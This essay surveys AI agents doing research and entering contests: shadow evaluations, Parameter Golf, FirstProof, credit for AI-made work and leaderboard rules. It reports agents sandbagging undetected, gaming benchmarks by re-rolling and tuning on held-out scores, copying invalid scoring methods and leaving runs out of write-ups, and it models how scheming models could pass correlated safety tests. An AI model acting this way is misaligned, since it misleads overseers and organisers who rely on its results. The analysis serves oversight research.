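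More recent models have come closer to human standards on varied work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and graded them by the same standards as people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 percent. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher to automate his own job, models had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard for an employee. Few of these tasks are as long or as open-ended as writing a conference paper, so the results don't settle how the same models would do in a shadow evaluation.

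### Unspent budgets and withheld effort

Both main runs in Kirgis and colleagues' study ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, although the agents could check the budget at any time and were encouraged to use it. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the draft again. Many PostTrainBench agents also stopped early, some after two or three of their ten hours. The benchmark's maintainers told the GPT-5.5 agent to continue each time it stopped.

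This looks like poor judgement of time and resources, with no sign that the agents deliberately held back. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over the question on tables, it made the opposite mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that agents learn how long work takes from human writing and underestimate how much they can do in an hour.

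Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5 because, they say, Anthropic deliberately restricted its abilities in frontier AI research. Fable 5's poor result on InnovationEval may therefore understate what the underlying model could do. The restriction also poses a problem for automated alignment research, because training a model to lie less takes many of the same skills as training it to be more capable.

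Deliberate underperformance would be harder to notice. Rank and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gasteiger and colleagues, *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, in which models underperformed on machine learning experiments and monitors with no special training for the task did not detect it. In the auditing study by Marks and colleagues, two agents missed a model instructed to do poor work on AI research.

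A scored contest offers some protection against deliberate underperformance, because an organiser can compare an agent's result with those of other models or people. On an open research question, nobody knows what full effort would have produced. If the agents in the shadow evaluations had been trying to fail, their papers might have looked much the same, and only their logs could have shown the difference.

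### How sound-looking research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues warn that safety assessments could mislead even without deliberate sabotage. They imagine a series of models, each helping to assess its successor. Each assessment must include an estimate of how likely the successor is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective.

Their first premise is that nobody can measure this directly. A company can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what happens. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and model organisms, and judge how much these reveal about the real model. Experts disagree on such judgements, and the history of science suggests that even when they agree, they can be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

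Physics recovered because further experiments exposed the mistake. The second premise is that alignment can't rely on this kind of correction, since a company might discover that its assessment was wrong only after it had released a harmful model. Mistakes in capabilities research are easier to catch, because a failed idea usually leads to a poor benchmark score.

People also make mistakes that nobody catches, so Bowkis and colleagues need a third premise, that agents' mistakes will be harder to find. They give several reasons. Training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they don't. Agents also make mistakes no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to check, and their arguments may eventually become too hard for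 people to follow.

The last premise is that agents sharing weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes, as do studies that share an assumption. An assessor who combines such studies as if they were independent will become too confident, even if each study states its own uncertainty correctly.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is scheming. Ten studies test it. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, while one that is scheming passes each test half the time. If the model passes all ten and the tests are independent, the probability that it is scheming falls to

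1 / (1 + 2¹⁰) ≈ 0.001.

Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption, which has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, even a scheming model passes everything. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten tests is then 0.1 + 0.9/1024, or about 0.101, and the probability that the model is scheming after ten passes is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 0.09.

The risk is about ninety times higher than the assessor thinks. Running another ninety studies of the same kind would barely reduce that risk, because they would all fail if the assumption were wrong. Similarity between entries helps on a leaderboard by limiting how far luck can raise the best score, but similarity between these studies makes a large body of evidence much weaker than it looks.

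### Testing the argument on the cases

The alignment challenges support the first premise. In two cases, the score was precise, but people still had to judge what it meant. The agents' best method against deception did far better on its benchmark than in conversations with Petri. Builders of lie-detection datasets had to infer what a model believed before they could label its statements as lies.

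The evidence that agents' errors are hard to spot is mixed. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations saw the faults clearly, and Owen and Bye found the repeated runs that Sol's write-up had left out. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But these checks took a lot of work. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, and Epoch had to examine transcripts as well as write-ups. In Arcadia's first run, a researcher who knew the task well missed gaming that was discovered only when colleagues questioned the agents. An error that every check missed would not appear in any of these studies, so they can't show how common such errors are.

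There are clear signs that models' errors are correlated. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude models invented the methods, approved the code, tested the trained models in conversation and searched the transcripts for cheating. These checks are useful, but a blind spot shared by Claude models could affect all of them. Using another company's model may help only a little, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on the question about tables.

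None of the cases included a complete safety assessment. The closest was Anthropic's test with planted saboteurs, in which the agent lost evidence of sabotage when it condensed its transcripts into one report. This was a failure to combine evidence, though a simpler one than Bowkis and colleagues describe.

### Could better metrics solve the problem?

One reply is that researchers can turn more of this work into scored tasks. Marks argued for doing so in auditing. Once people had built benchmarks for the ten alignment failures, agents found methods that also improved results on tests the agents had not tuned for. In capabilities research, OpenRSI, an open research project, is converting model-development projects into tasks with fixed automatic checks. One of its sample tasks uses about 20,000 H100-hours per run.

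Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to measure agents on judgements that are hard to check. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from a finished project it hasn't seen, then compare its next steps with what people did. They could also test whether a new method of supervision helps non-experts reach the right answers to questions that otherwise only experts can judge. Agents could also predict sets of related events, which would show whether they handle correlated evidence properly.

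Another proposal would score summaries of research. One agent would produce a few new results meant to capture what a large body of work had found, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those results. People would then have much less to check. But this score would reward preserving the original conclusions whether or not they are true. If all the studies shared a false assumption, a summary that passed it on would score well.

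AI reviewers could also provide a score. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the reviewers' verdicts might be useful for training, because the reviewers recognised many faults that the agents couldn't fix. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the agents' own reviewer would have recognised a good one. That reviewer also tended to give a "weak reject" where the human experts saw no case for acceptance. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its recommendation too much weight.

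A metric also becomes less informative once agents optimise for it. Petri was an independent check on the small models in Chen and colleagues' main study, but Claude Sonnet 5 optimised for it when working on an early version of Opus 4.8. Finding out how much of the resulting improvement was real would require another test. Capability researchers have a similar problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

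Better metrics can therefore give agents more useful work, but someone still has to decide whether each metric measures the right thing and when it no longer does. Agents could do some of this too by writing the benchmarks, though Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent's metric would spread to all the research that relied on it.

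## Parameter Golf, an open contest full of coding agents

OpenAI ran Parameter Golf, a contest to train very small language models, in spring 2026. It had nothing to do with alignment, but it was far larger than any of the alignment challenges. More than 1,000 people made over 2,000 submissions, while Aletheia's Quest had 19 active teams. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes how coding agents affected the contest and reports that the vast majority of submitters mentioned using them.

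### The task

Each entry was a program that trained a language model from scratch. The program and the trained model together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100 chips. The model then had to predict the text of a fixed set of web pages that it hadn't trained on.

A participant's history of the contest, *Parameter Golf: Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM*, explains the score, which is measured in bits per byte. Each token (a word or part of a word) adds −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 adds 1 bit, and 0.01 adds about 6.6 bits. The score is the total number of bits divided by the number of bytes in the text, and lower is better. A model that gave every possible byte equal probability would score 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244 and the winner scored 1.0565, which is 14 percent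 lower.

Entrants had the test pages on their own machines and reported their own scores. The final ranking used the same pages, so the contest had no hidden test.

The contest ran from 18 March to 30 April, about six weeks, according to OpenAI's published terms, although OpenAI later said it lasted eight. Strong entrants could win job interviews. Runpod supplied the chips, and its *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that participants used $249,550 of free computing credits.

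### Cheap code and expensive chips

OpenAI says agents made it easier to join because entrants could set up experiments faster and find their way around unfamiliar code. One entrant's diary supports this. In *Return to the Competition*, anthonymaio describes spending two hours on research with an agent system and three hours building an entry that combined four techniques from other people's work. After more tuning, anthonymaio believed it was in first place, for $80 of computing in all. (It later turned out to rely on a disputed method.)

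Agents did not lower the price of renting chips, and anthonymaio ran out of money twice. At the $21.52 an hour quoted in the diary, ten minutes of training and ten of testing cost about $7. Runpod's credits averaged $92 per redeemed code, enough for about 13 such runs, so an agent could easily write more experiments than its owner could afford to run. Luck with hardware also mattered, because some rented machines took 216 milliseconds per training step and others took 91 with the same type of chip. A model on a fast machine therefore trained on 2.4 times as much text in its ten minutes.

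With so few runs available, starting from an entry that already worked made sense. Two of anthonymaio's experiments with techniques from research papers made the score worse by 0.139 and 0.211. A compression method copied from a leading entry worked immediately and improved it by about 0.003. OpenAI likewise found that many submissions were small changes to the top entries. This copying spread good ideas quickly but produced a lot of noise.

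In *Parameter Golf: What Really Works?*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) found that just over half of 429 submissions scoring below 1.10 used the same three core techniques, but few were exact copies. The twelve most common techniques appeared in 222 different combinations, and the most popular combination accounted for only 6 percent of the entries.

### How one line of entries developed

CodeSOTA's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reproduces the official leaderboard with its notes on what each entry used. It warns that an entry's place on the leaderboard doesn't show which code it came from. In the table below, each entry after the first explicitly builds on the one before it.

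| Date | Entry | Contributor | Main additions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | #1729 | romeerp | Separate markers for capital letters | 1.0678 |
| 19 April | #1736 | dexhunter | Gates on the attention layers | 1.0655 |
| 23 April | #1787 | nprime06 | A new attention gate, optimiser changes | 1.0634 |
| 27 April | #1855 | codemath3000 | Correction of rounding errors, better file compression, nine new settings | 1.0611 |
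| 29 April | #1945 | alertcat | Extra precision for sensitive weights, adjusted outputs | 1.0594 |
| 30 April | #1953 | andrewbaggio1 | Longer passages at test time, new settings | 1.0586 |
| 30 April | #2014 | simonbissonnette | Training passages that grow longer | 1.0576 |

The first entry, by romeerp, made room for other words in the vocabulary. An ordinary vocabulary has separate items for "the", "The" and "THE", but romeerp's stores only "the" and puts a marker before it when the text has capitals.

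Later entrants added methods for fitting a better model into 16 megabytes. Entries store weights as rounded numbers to save space, but rounding makes predictions worse. codemath3000's entry included a small file of corrections for the rounding errors. alertcat then used entry #1908's method of storing the most sensitive weights more precisely. romeerp had also written #1908 but couldn't get the chips needed to validate it. In *RECORD*, another entrant reran the identical code and said that any record should go to romeerp.

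Seven people improved the score by 0.0102 in eleven days, and no single step gained more than 0.0023. The leaderboard gives p-values of 0.034, 0.063 and 0.011 for the last three steps, based on repeated training runs. These tests help rule out a lucky training run, but they don't correct for entrants trying many versions on the same test pages and submitting the best.

codemath3000 won the contest with #2135, at 1.0565. The leaderboard compares it with #2014 but names a different entry, #2130, as its base. It doesn't say which ideas came from agents for any of these entries.

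### Invalid methods that spread

Some entrants added an n-gram cache, a table that records which tokens followed which earlier in the test. If a phrase comes up again, the cache raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. The idea is reasonable, but many versions produced invalid scores.

On 26 March, RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) claimed a score of 0.1003 for an entry that scored 1.1271 without such additions. The entry listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and its checklist marked every rule as passed. An organiser rejected it because the cache used the token it was supposed to predict and because its probabilities didn't add up correctly. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026) lists a claim of 0.00000035 from the next day, which would mean encoding a million bytes of unseen text in about a third of a bit.

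According to anthonymaio, the organisers banned n-gram caches on 27 March, including in entries already submitted. A day later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 co-wrote a code change that copied RoyiRa's method into another participant's project, where it was labelled "proven" and "legal". The same change left a different n-gram feature switched off as "legally gray", so whoever wrote it was paying some attention to the rules.

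OpenAI repeatedly saw agents copy an idea from someone else's invalid entry that had scored unusually well, then keep developing it. Unlike Vaid's agents, which had copied cheats that broke an explicit rule, some of these agents and their owners probably mistook the method for a valid one.

A later method had a less obvious mathematical fault. It mixed the model's predictions with those of an old compression program that works on single bytes, so it had to turn word probabilities into letter probabilities. For example, if eight three-letter words each had a probability of 1/8 and all started with different letters, the method would give each letter the cube root of 1/8, which is 1/2. The eight possible first letters would then have a total probability of 4 instead of 1. The claimed scores for entries using this method were between 0.8 and 1.0. Correcting the calculation eliminated the gain.

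anthonymaio's best entry, which claimed 0.7406, adjusted a few parameters for each passage using the same tokens it was about to be scored on. A rival copied an earlier version, improved the rounding and claimed 0.7271. After someone questioned whether the method was legal, anthonymaio built a version that learned only from text already scored. The diary says that this kept about 5 percent of the gain. But the scores it gives are 1.1775 with the adjustment and 1.1602 without, which would make the legal version slightly harmful.

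Before the dispute, anthonymaio had asked seven AI models to review the code. They agreed on three bugs, but fixing any of them made the score worse, so anthonymaio concluded that all seven models were wrong. The score was not a reliable way to test the fixes, however, because the method was fitting itself to the answers, a flaw that was not among the three bugs.

Honest mistakes also spread by copying. *Six Weeks to Build the Best LLM* describes a data preparation script that many entrants had copied since #1736. By default, it started the training data at document 10,000, although the test used documents 0 to 49,999. Anyone who kept the default was training on 80 percent of the test. On the last day, this overlap produced scores as low as 1.043, a larger improvement than the seven people in the table had made together. Most of the affected entrants didn't know about the fault. The organisers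 disqualified their entries but kept #1736 on the leaderboard, so they presumably judged that its score was unaffected.

Invalid entries may also have distorted research on the contest. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that one type of n-gram method was the most useful technique among strong entries, with an average advantage of 0.080, nearly half of the official leaderboard's total improvement. They excluded scores below 0.9 as suspected leaks, but anthonymaio's banned cache scored 0.9642 and would have passed this filter. The winning entry used a corrected n-gram method, so the idea has some value, though probably much less than 0.080.

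### Review by organisers and participants

The organisers started with incomplete rules. anthonymaio quotes one saying that evaluation methods were "unrestricted". Partway through, a public discussion produced four conditions:

- A prediction could not depend on the token being predicted.
- The probabilities had to add up to exactly 1.
- A model could learn from a test passage only after being scored on it.
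- A model could score each token only once.

OpenAI sometimes received hundreds of submissions a day, too many for people to read while keeping the leaderboard up to date. It built a triage tool on Codex, its coding agent, to monitor new submissions and flag them for human review. The company doesn't report how often the tool missed an invalid entry or flagged a valid one. It says it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and checked that each had set a record when submitted. CodeSOTA lists 47 such entries, not counting the starting model, which was few enough to reproduce.

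Entrants still had to wait for official results. In April, anthonymaio complained that in late March the official leaderboard hadn't changed since the 19th and nobody could tell where they stood. During such a delay, other people could build on a high-scoring entry before an organiser had ruled on it.

A separate track accepted unusual ideas without requiring them to set a record, and OpenAI judged these entries more on technical interest than on score. OpenAI's 15 favourites included models that don't write text one token at a time. About half of the entries on this track's leaderboard beat the starting model, and the best scored 1.12. OpenAI thinks agents were particularly helpful here because they made speculative ideas easier to try. For example, an entrant called anthonymaio submitted two diffusion models, which build up text by removing noise.

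OpenAI's terms excluded submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means", but the company welcomed entries that agents had helped to write. It evidently did not apply the ban to code that a person submitted.

Participants built tools for following the contest and checking entries. One entrant, notapplica, worked with a coding agent to publish a running bulletin that explained leading methods and major events. *Parameter Golf — Experiment Lab* ranked 456 submissions and marked those that organisers had closed. *learn parameter golf* turned 1,614 submissions into a guide to their techniques. Such guides help newcomers, but they could also make a popular invalid method easier to find.

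Some tools checked entries for specific faults. abi2024 (2026), in *agent-pgolf*, used Claude Code to build a program that checks how an entry counts bytes. The score is divided by the number of bytes, so counting 5 percent too many would make a true score of 1.10 appear as about 1.05. newjordan (2026) wrote a checker for missing files and incorrect submission details after an organiser closed one of newjordan's entries. Such a checker could reduce paperwork for organisers but couldn't replace their review, because a complete set of files can still contain an invalid method.

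### How much the agents added

Nobody measured how much agents improved the contest's scores. OpenAI relied on what submitters chose to mention, and there was no comparable group working without agents. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tracked 84 techniques across the submissions, but not agent use.

The closest evidence comes from a separate experiment in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), which started ten agents from the 1.0810 record of 9 April on the same task. Each agent specialised in one part of the problem, such as the tokenizer or the optimiser. People set up the system but made no choices during the search. After 900 trials, the agents had lowered the score to 1.0722.

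Shorter runs of 200 trials tested how the agents' organisation affected the result:

| Agents | Best score after 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Ten specialists | 1.0731 |
| Ten without specialities | 1.0745 |
| One agent | 1.0754 |
| Without a shared record of earlier trials | 1.0774 |

The agents did worst when they couldn't see earlier results, which is consistent with OpenAI's view that open sharing helped entrants improve. There was only one run of each kind, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

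Like the contest's entrants, the agents mostly combined known techniques, but they had enough compute for far more attempts. At ten minutes each, 900 trials would take 150 hours of training on eight H100s, while Runpod's average credit paid for about two hours. The contest's entrants, with an unknown amount of help from their own agents, had lowered the experiment's starting record of 1.0810 to 1.0719 by 14 April, five days after it was set.

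## Who gets the credit

Credit for a contest entry determines who gets the money, whose name goes on the work and who answers for its mistakes. All three fall to the same person when that person builds the entry alone, but they can be separated when an agent builds it. Suppose someone gives an agent the rules of a lie-detection contest and $200 of computing, leaves it to work alone, and it wins. The prize should probably go to this person, who paid for the attempt and, unlike the agent, can receive money. But the person has a weak claim to authorship, having contributed almost nothing to the method. And if the detector is later found to flag honest replies, someone has to withdraw it and warn its users, which the agent can't do because its session has ended.

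Mathematicians face the same problem with a much larger prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. He had relied heavily on Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic数学家借助Claude攻克黎曼猜想，百万美元奖金该给谁成难题* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided who deserves the credit, and that it won't pay until mathematicians have extracted enough understandable knowledge from the proof. According to the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), it wrote its rules for assigning credit when computers could do far less, but it still considers their principles valid.

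### FirstProof

FirstProof, a mathematics challenge held in February 2026, showed how much who gets the credit can depend on what the people working with an agent do. A group of mathematicians released ten problems from their own research, kept their proofs unpublished, and gave anyone about a week to solve the problems. They wanted proofs that an AI system had produced without any mathematical ideas from people, but they didn't enforce this or grade the entries.

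Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that Google DeepMind's agent solved six of the ten problems. The agent, Aletheia, is unrelated to the lie-detection contest. Experts agreed that five of the solutions were correct, and five out of seven accepted the sixth. The agent gave no answer to the other four problems.

The team published a "human-AI interaction card", a short table of who did what, with a link to the full prompts and outputs. In plain words, it lists these steps:

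| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Paste in the problem, word for word | Person |
| Produce a solution | Aletheia |
| Supply a fixed prompt for checking and writing up the solution | Person |
| Check the solution and write it up | Gemini 3 Deep Think |

The card omits one human decision. The team ran two versions of Aletheia and used its own expertise to choose a preferred solution to each problem. One version solved four problems and the other solved five, with three in common, so together they solved six. Picking at random would have given 4.5 correct solutions on average, about one and a half fewer than the team's choices gave. Feng, Jung and colleagues disclose this step in their text and acknowledge that such selection can be a large advantage.

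People were more involved in OpenAI's entry. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" of a model that was still in training and solved more problems as training continued. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs, and for some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI thinks at least five of the proofs are probably correct. It later added examples that imitate its exchanges with the model, but the original transcripts would be more useful for judging credit.

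The totals of six and five therefore can't be used to rank the two systems. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge how much of such work was human. For the next round, the organisers ran four systems themselves instead of relying on entrants' accounts. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave each system 24 hours with no further human input and committed to publishing the code and logs. This procedure establishes what people did during the run, but not how much of a system's success came from its designers.

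### Could an alignment contest use the card?

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) proposes the card as a standard way to report what AI contributed to a proof. The card for a paper about networks describes a collaboration in which Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, then two mathematicians worked out the details and found simpler proofs.

A card would work well for the agents in the weak-to-strong study, which got little from people besides starting directions and baseline code. EleutherAI spent a month directing agents for its entry in Aletheia's Quest, and a card recording all of that would be too long for anyone to read. Feng, Trinh and colleagues accept that their template won't suit every project and suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs.

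An alignment contest could instead limit the card to decisions that changed the entry, such as who proposed the method and who stopped an unpromising line of work. The card should also say who chose the version to submit and how many versions they chose from. That choice can matter more in a scored contest than it did in FirstProof, because an entrant may have hundreds of versions. The card should also list the scores the agents saw. No person wrote that feedback, but the weak-to-strong agents depended on it throughout their search.

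Organisers would still need the logs to check the card, because entrants can have reasons to overstate or understate AI's role. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observe that mathematicians can attract publicity by exaggerating AI's part in their work. An entrant who hopes a contest will lead to a job offer might prefer to understate it.

### Rules for prizes and authorship

Contests usually avoid measuring anyone's contribution. Before Aletheia's Quest, Cadenza Labs announced that it would split prizes evenly among a team's members and check each member's eligibility separately. All submitted code would become public under the MIT licence, which lets others reuse it freely. The announced terms don't mention coding agents, so one person running many of them would keep a whole prize that five people doing the same work by hand would have to split.

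Some contests have rules on automated tools. Under the *Code of Conduct & Rules* of ML Marathon, a University of Wisconsin–Madison event with challenges hosted on Kaggle, entrants may use coding agents and are expected to. They must verify a model's output before submitting it, explain in their write-up what they used each tool for, and credit ideas they take from other teams. PokeAgent's *Official Competition Rules* allow automated machine learning tools that are available to everyone at little or no cost, or that meet the host's standard of reasonableness. DrivenData's *Problem description* requires winners of contests on its platform to document their solutions before they receive money or recognition.

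Turing's *The Frontier AI Data Scientist Challenge* requires each entry to be the work of a single individual. The rule clearly excludes teams, but it is less clear whether it allows an entry from one person whose agents chose the method and wrote all the code.

Nearly all journals and conferences refuse to name an AI system as an author. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, argues that credit and responsibility should stay with people. Feng, Trinh and colleagues say the main reason not to name AI systems as authors is accountability, because an author answers for everything in a paper, including whether it credits earlier work properly, and only a person can do that. They followed this principle even for a paper whose mathematics came entirely from Aletheia. Its human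 author can answer for errors, but a reader who saw only the author's name would wrongly assume that person found the proof.

Agents4Science, a 2025 conference, took the opposite approach and required an AI system as first author. *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argues that bans encourage researchers to hide or minimise AI's contribution. Authors had to estimate how much humans and AI each contributed to four stages of their work: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing.

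In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report that AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage in 23.3 percent of the 253 complete submissions and in 14.9 percent of the 48 accepted papers. They take this as a sign that better work involved more human input. But 14.9 percent is only about seven papers, so chance could explain the difference. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submissions (56.7 percent) and accepted papers (55.3 percent).

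Naming an AI system as first author also gave no one a way to hold it responsible. An automated check found possible invented references in more than half of the submissions, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that human co-authors need to check references carefully. The disclosure form is the conference's most useful idea for contests, and it would work just as well if all the authors were human.

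### Who contributed what

The people who choose the problem and the metric have a strong claim to credit, because agents can't improve a score until someone has defined it. In Aletheia's Quest, dataset teams could earn a total of $225,000, not counting computing costs, which was more than four times the prize pool for detectors. Contests that reuse public benchmarks usually don't pay the people who built them, but can still cite their work.

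Whoever directs the agents normally collects the prize. This is fair when the person chooses hypotheses and interprets results, as EleutherAI's researchers did. Someone who only starts the agents has a weaker claim, but that may not matter in a contest that pays for results. Organisers should still care about responsibility, because people can only answer properly for work they can check. They can at least require a named person to explain the entry and withdraw it if it fails. Withdrawal needn't imply blame, just as Parameter Golf's organisers disqualified entries even when the entrants had trained on test data by mistake.

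Earlier entrants are easy to overlook, and agents make their ideas harder to trace. OpenAI says coding agents created new attribution problems in Parameter Golf. It says one of its favourite entries, #60, combined improvements from #50, #42 "and likely #39", so even the organiser wasn't certain where the ideas came from. In FirstProof's second round, several AI solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues say reviewers would have flagged this as plagiarism if a person had done it.

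An agent's logs may not show that it borrowed someone else's work. Feng, Trinh and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning to check that it hadn't copied published solutions, but they warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. Alper and colleagues want authors to search for the sources behind an AI-assisted result and say so when they can't identify them. Contest organizers could ask the same of winners.

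The Clay Mathematics Institute may credit earlier work by mentioning it in the prize citation or recommending that its author share the award, according to a rule quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, declined the institute's prize partly because the institute had left out Richard Hamilton, whose work he had built on.

The model's developer also contributed, but its customers have usually already paid for that contribution. Naming the exact model gives the developer recognition and helps other people repeat the work. The agent can't spend a prize or correct a mistake months later, but it should still be named so that people don't get credit for ideas they didn't have. A contribution statement can name the agent without making it an author.

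### Running the agents without the idea

One way to measure a person's share of the credit would be to run the agents with and without that person's idea and take the difference in score. The study of ten alignment failures made this comparison for human proposals and found no measurable benefit. However, this method has serious problems as a way to divide a prize.

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a small contribution takes many runs to detect. Suppose repeated runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.03 and the idea adds 0.02. With *n* runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

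0.03 × √(2/*n*).

This falls to 0.01, half the size of the effect, only when *n* reaches 18. The weak-to-strong search cost $18,000, so 36 runs at that price would cost $648,000, about thirteen times the prize pool of Aletheia's Quest.

People's measured contributions may also not add up to the total gain. Suppose agents score 0.60 alone and 0.70 with an idea from Alice, an idea from Bob, or both. When the agents have both ideas, removing either one leaves the score at 0.70, so each person appears to have contributed nothing. If the ideas only worked together, removing either would lower the score to 0.60, and each person would appear to deserve the whole gain of 0.10.

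Economists handle such cases with the Shapley value, which averages a person's effect over every order in which people could join. It would give Alice and Bob 0.05 each in both examples. But it requires a score for every combination of contributors. With ten people, that would mean scoring 1,024 combinations, each enough times to average out luck.

A deeper objection is that the measure rewards people for being hard to replace. An idea that this year's agents can't find may be obvious to next year's, so the same work could earn less credit. The idea may also be in the training data of a model trained after it became public, which would make the comparison useless. Scientists normally credit whoever found something first, even if somebody else would have found it a month later. Some contributions, such as the problem and the metric, can't be taken out at all because there would be no run without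 them.

The comparison is more useful for deciding how to organise research, for example whether to keep paying people to propose ideas. Organisers could assign credit for a borrowed component by retraining the finished entry without it. Each training run takes ten minutes in a contest like Parameter Golf. This shows how much the component matters to that entry, but not how much its inventor influenced the other choices.

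### Prizes for the model's developer

Organisers have good reasons to let a company compete with its own model. Its staff may have the best method, and a safety contest exists to find good methods. The company also paid to build the model. If organisers exclude the company, it can announce its results elsewhere, without a hidden test or independent judges. Alper and colleagues already complain that companies publicise mathematical results on commercial timetables before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

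The main objection is unequal access. Nobody outside OpenAI could have used the model it entered in FirstProof, so its result is weak evidence of what other entrants could have achieved with better methods. A developer may also have inside knowledge of a model being tested in the contest. Aletheia's Quest used Google's Gemma as one of its suspects, and a team at Google might have known things about Gemma's training that other teams didn't. In a safety contest, a company could also benefit from showing that its own models are easy to monitor.

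Prize money probably does little to motivate such a company. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a $1 million prize, but said it wouldn't seek the money. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. A $50,000 pool would matter even less to OpenAI, but it could pay for a small team's next project.

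Alignment contests should probably rank developers' entries but keep the cash for other teams. They should also require developers to enter a model that everyone can use. FirstProof's second round had that requirement, and OpenAI still entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The organisers took unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, but barred problem contributors from working for AI companies between March and September.

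Such a rule would also have to cover employees who enter on their own account. Alpöge works for Anthropic and used its model, but he announced the Riemann proof himself. He says Claude finished the argument impressively after he steered it towards the right framework. He hasn't said whether he will claim the prize.

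## Contest rules for automated entrants

Organisers wrote most contest rules for people, who can try only a limited number of ideas in a month. The table compares the results of the six main cases in which agents worked under different rules.

| Case | Who directed the agents | What the agents could see | How often they could submit | What they or others gamed | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
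| Aletheia's Quest | In EleutherAI's team, two researchers | Development data, leaderboard scores | Every 30 minutes | A rival team used a stronger judge than the rules allowed | Top entry 0.868, against about 0.97 for the leaderboard leader |
| Auditing game | Nobody during a run | The suspect model and, in some runs, its training data | One report per run | No gaming reported | Found some faults in a real Claude model and missed others |
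| Weak-to-strong supervision | Nobody after a vague starting direction | Test scores on request, other agents' findings | Without limit in the main experiment | Lucky seeds, labels inferred from scores, shortcuts in the data | Best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code |
| Ten alignment failures | Nobody after a briefing | Scores on named benchmarks, other agents' code | After each training run of about 30 minutes | Re-rolling, training data that copied a benchmark's format | All ten top methods still helped, though deception fell much less |
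| Arcadia's fleets | The researcher who set the task, with occasional comments | The leaderboard and one another's entries | A fleet submitted about every five minutes | Re-rolling, tuning on the held-out score | No separate final test |
| Parameter Golf | The entrants | The test text itself | As often as their owners could pay for chips | Invalid caches; some entrants trained on test text by mistake | No hidden test |

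In the three cases with scores on both familiar and new data, the scores on new data were worse. The weak-to-strong researchers also tried limiting submissions, but only a very strict cap suppressed the gaming. The information shown on the leaderboard and the contents of the final test probably matter more than a submission limit.

### What a leaderboard should reveal

Each score a leaderboard returns reveals a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder mechanism to reveal less. The organiser's program compares each entry's score with the same team's previous best. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, it shows the old best score again, so someone who regenerates an entry or changes one answer usually learns nothing. With a margin of 0.02 and a previous best of 0.84, an entry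 that scores 0.853 shows as 0.84, and one that scores 0.871 shows as 0.88.

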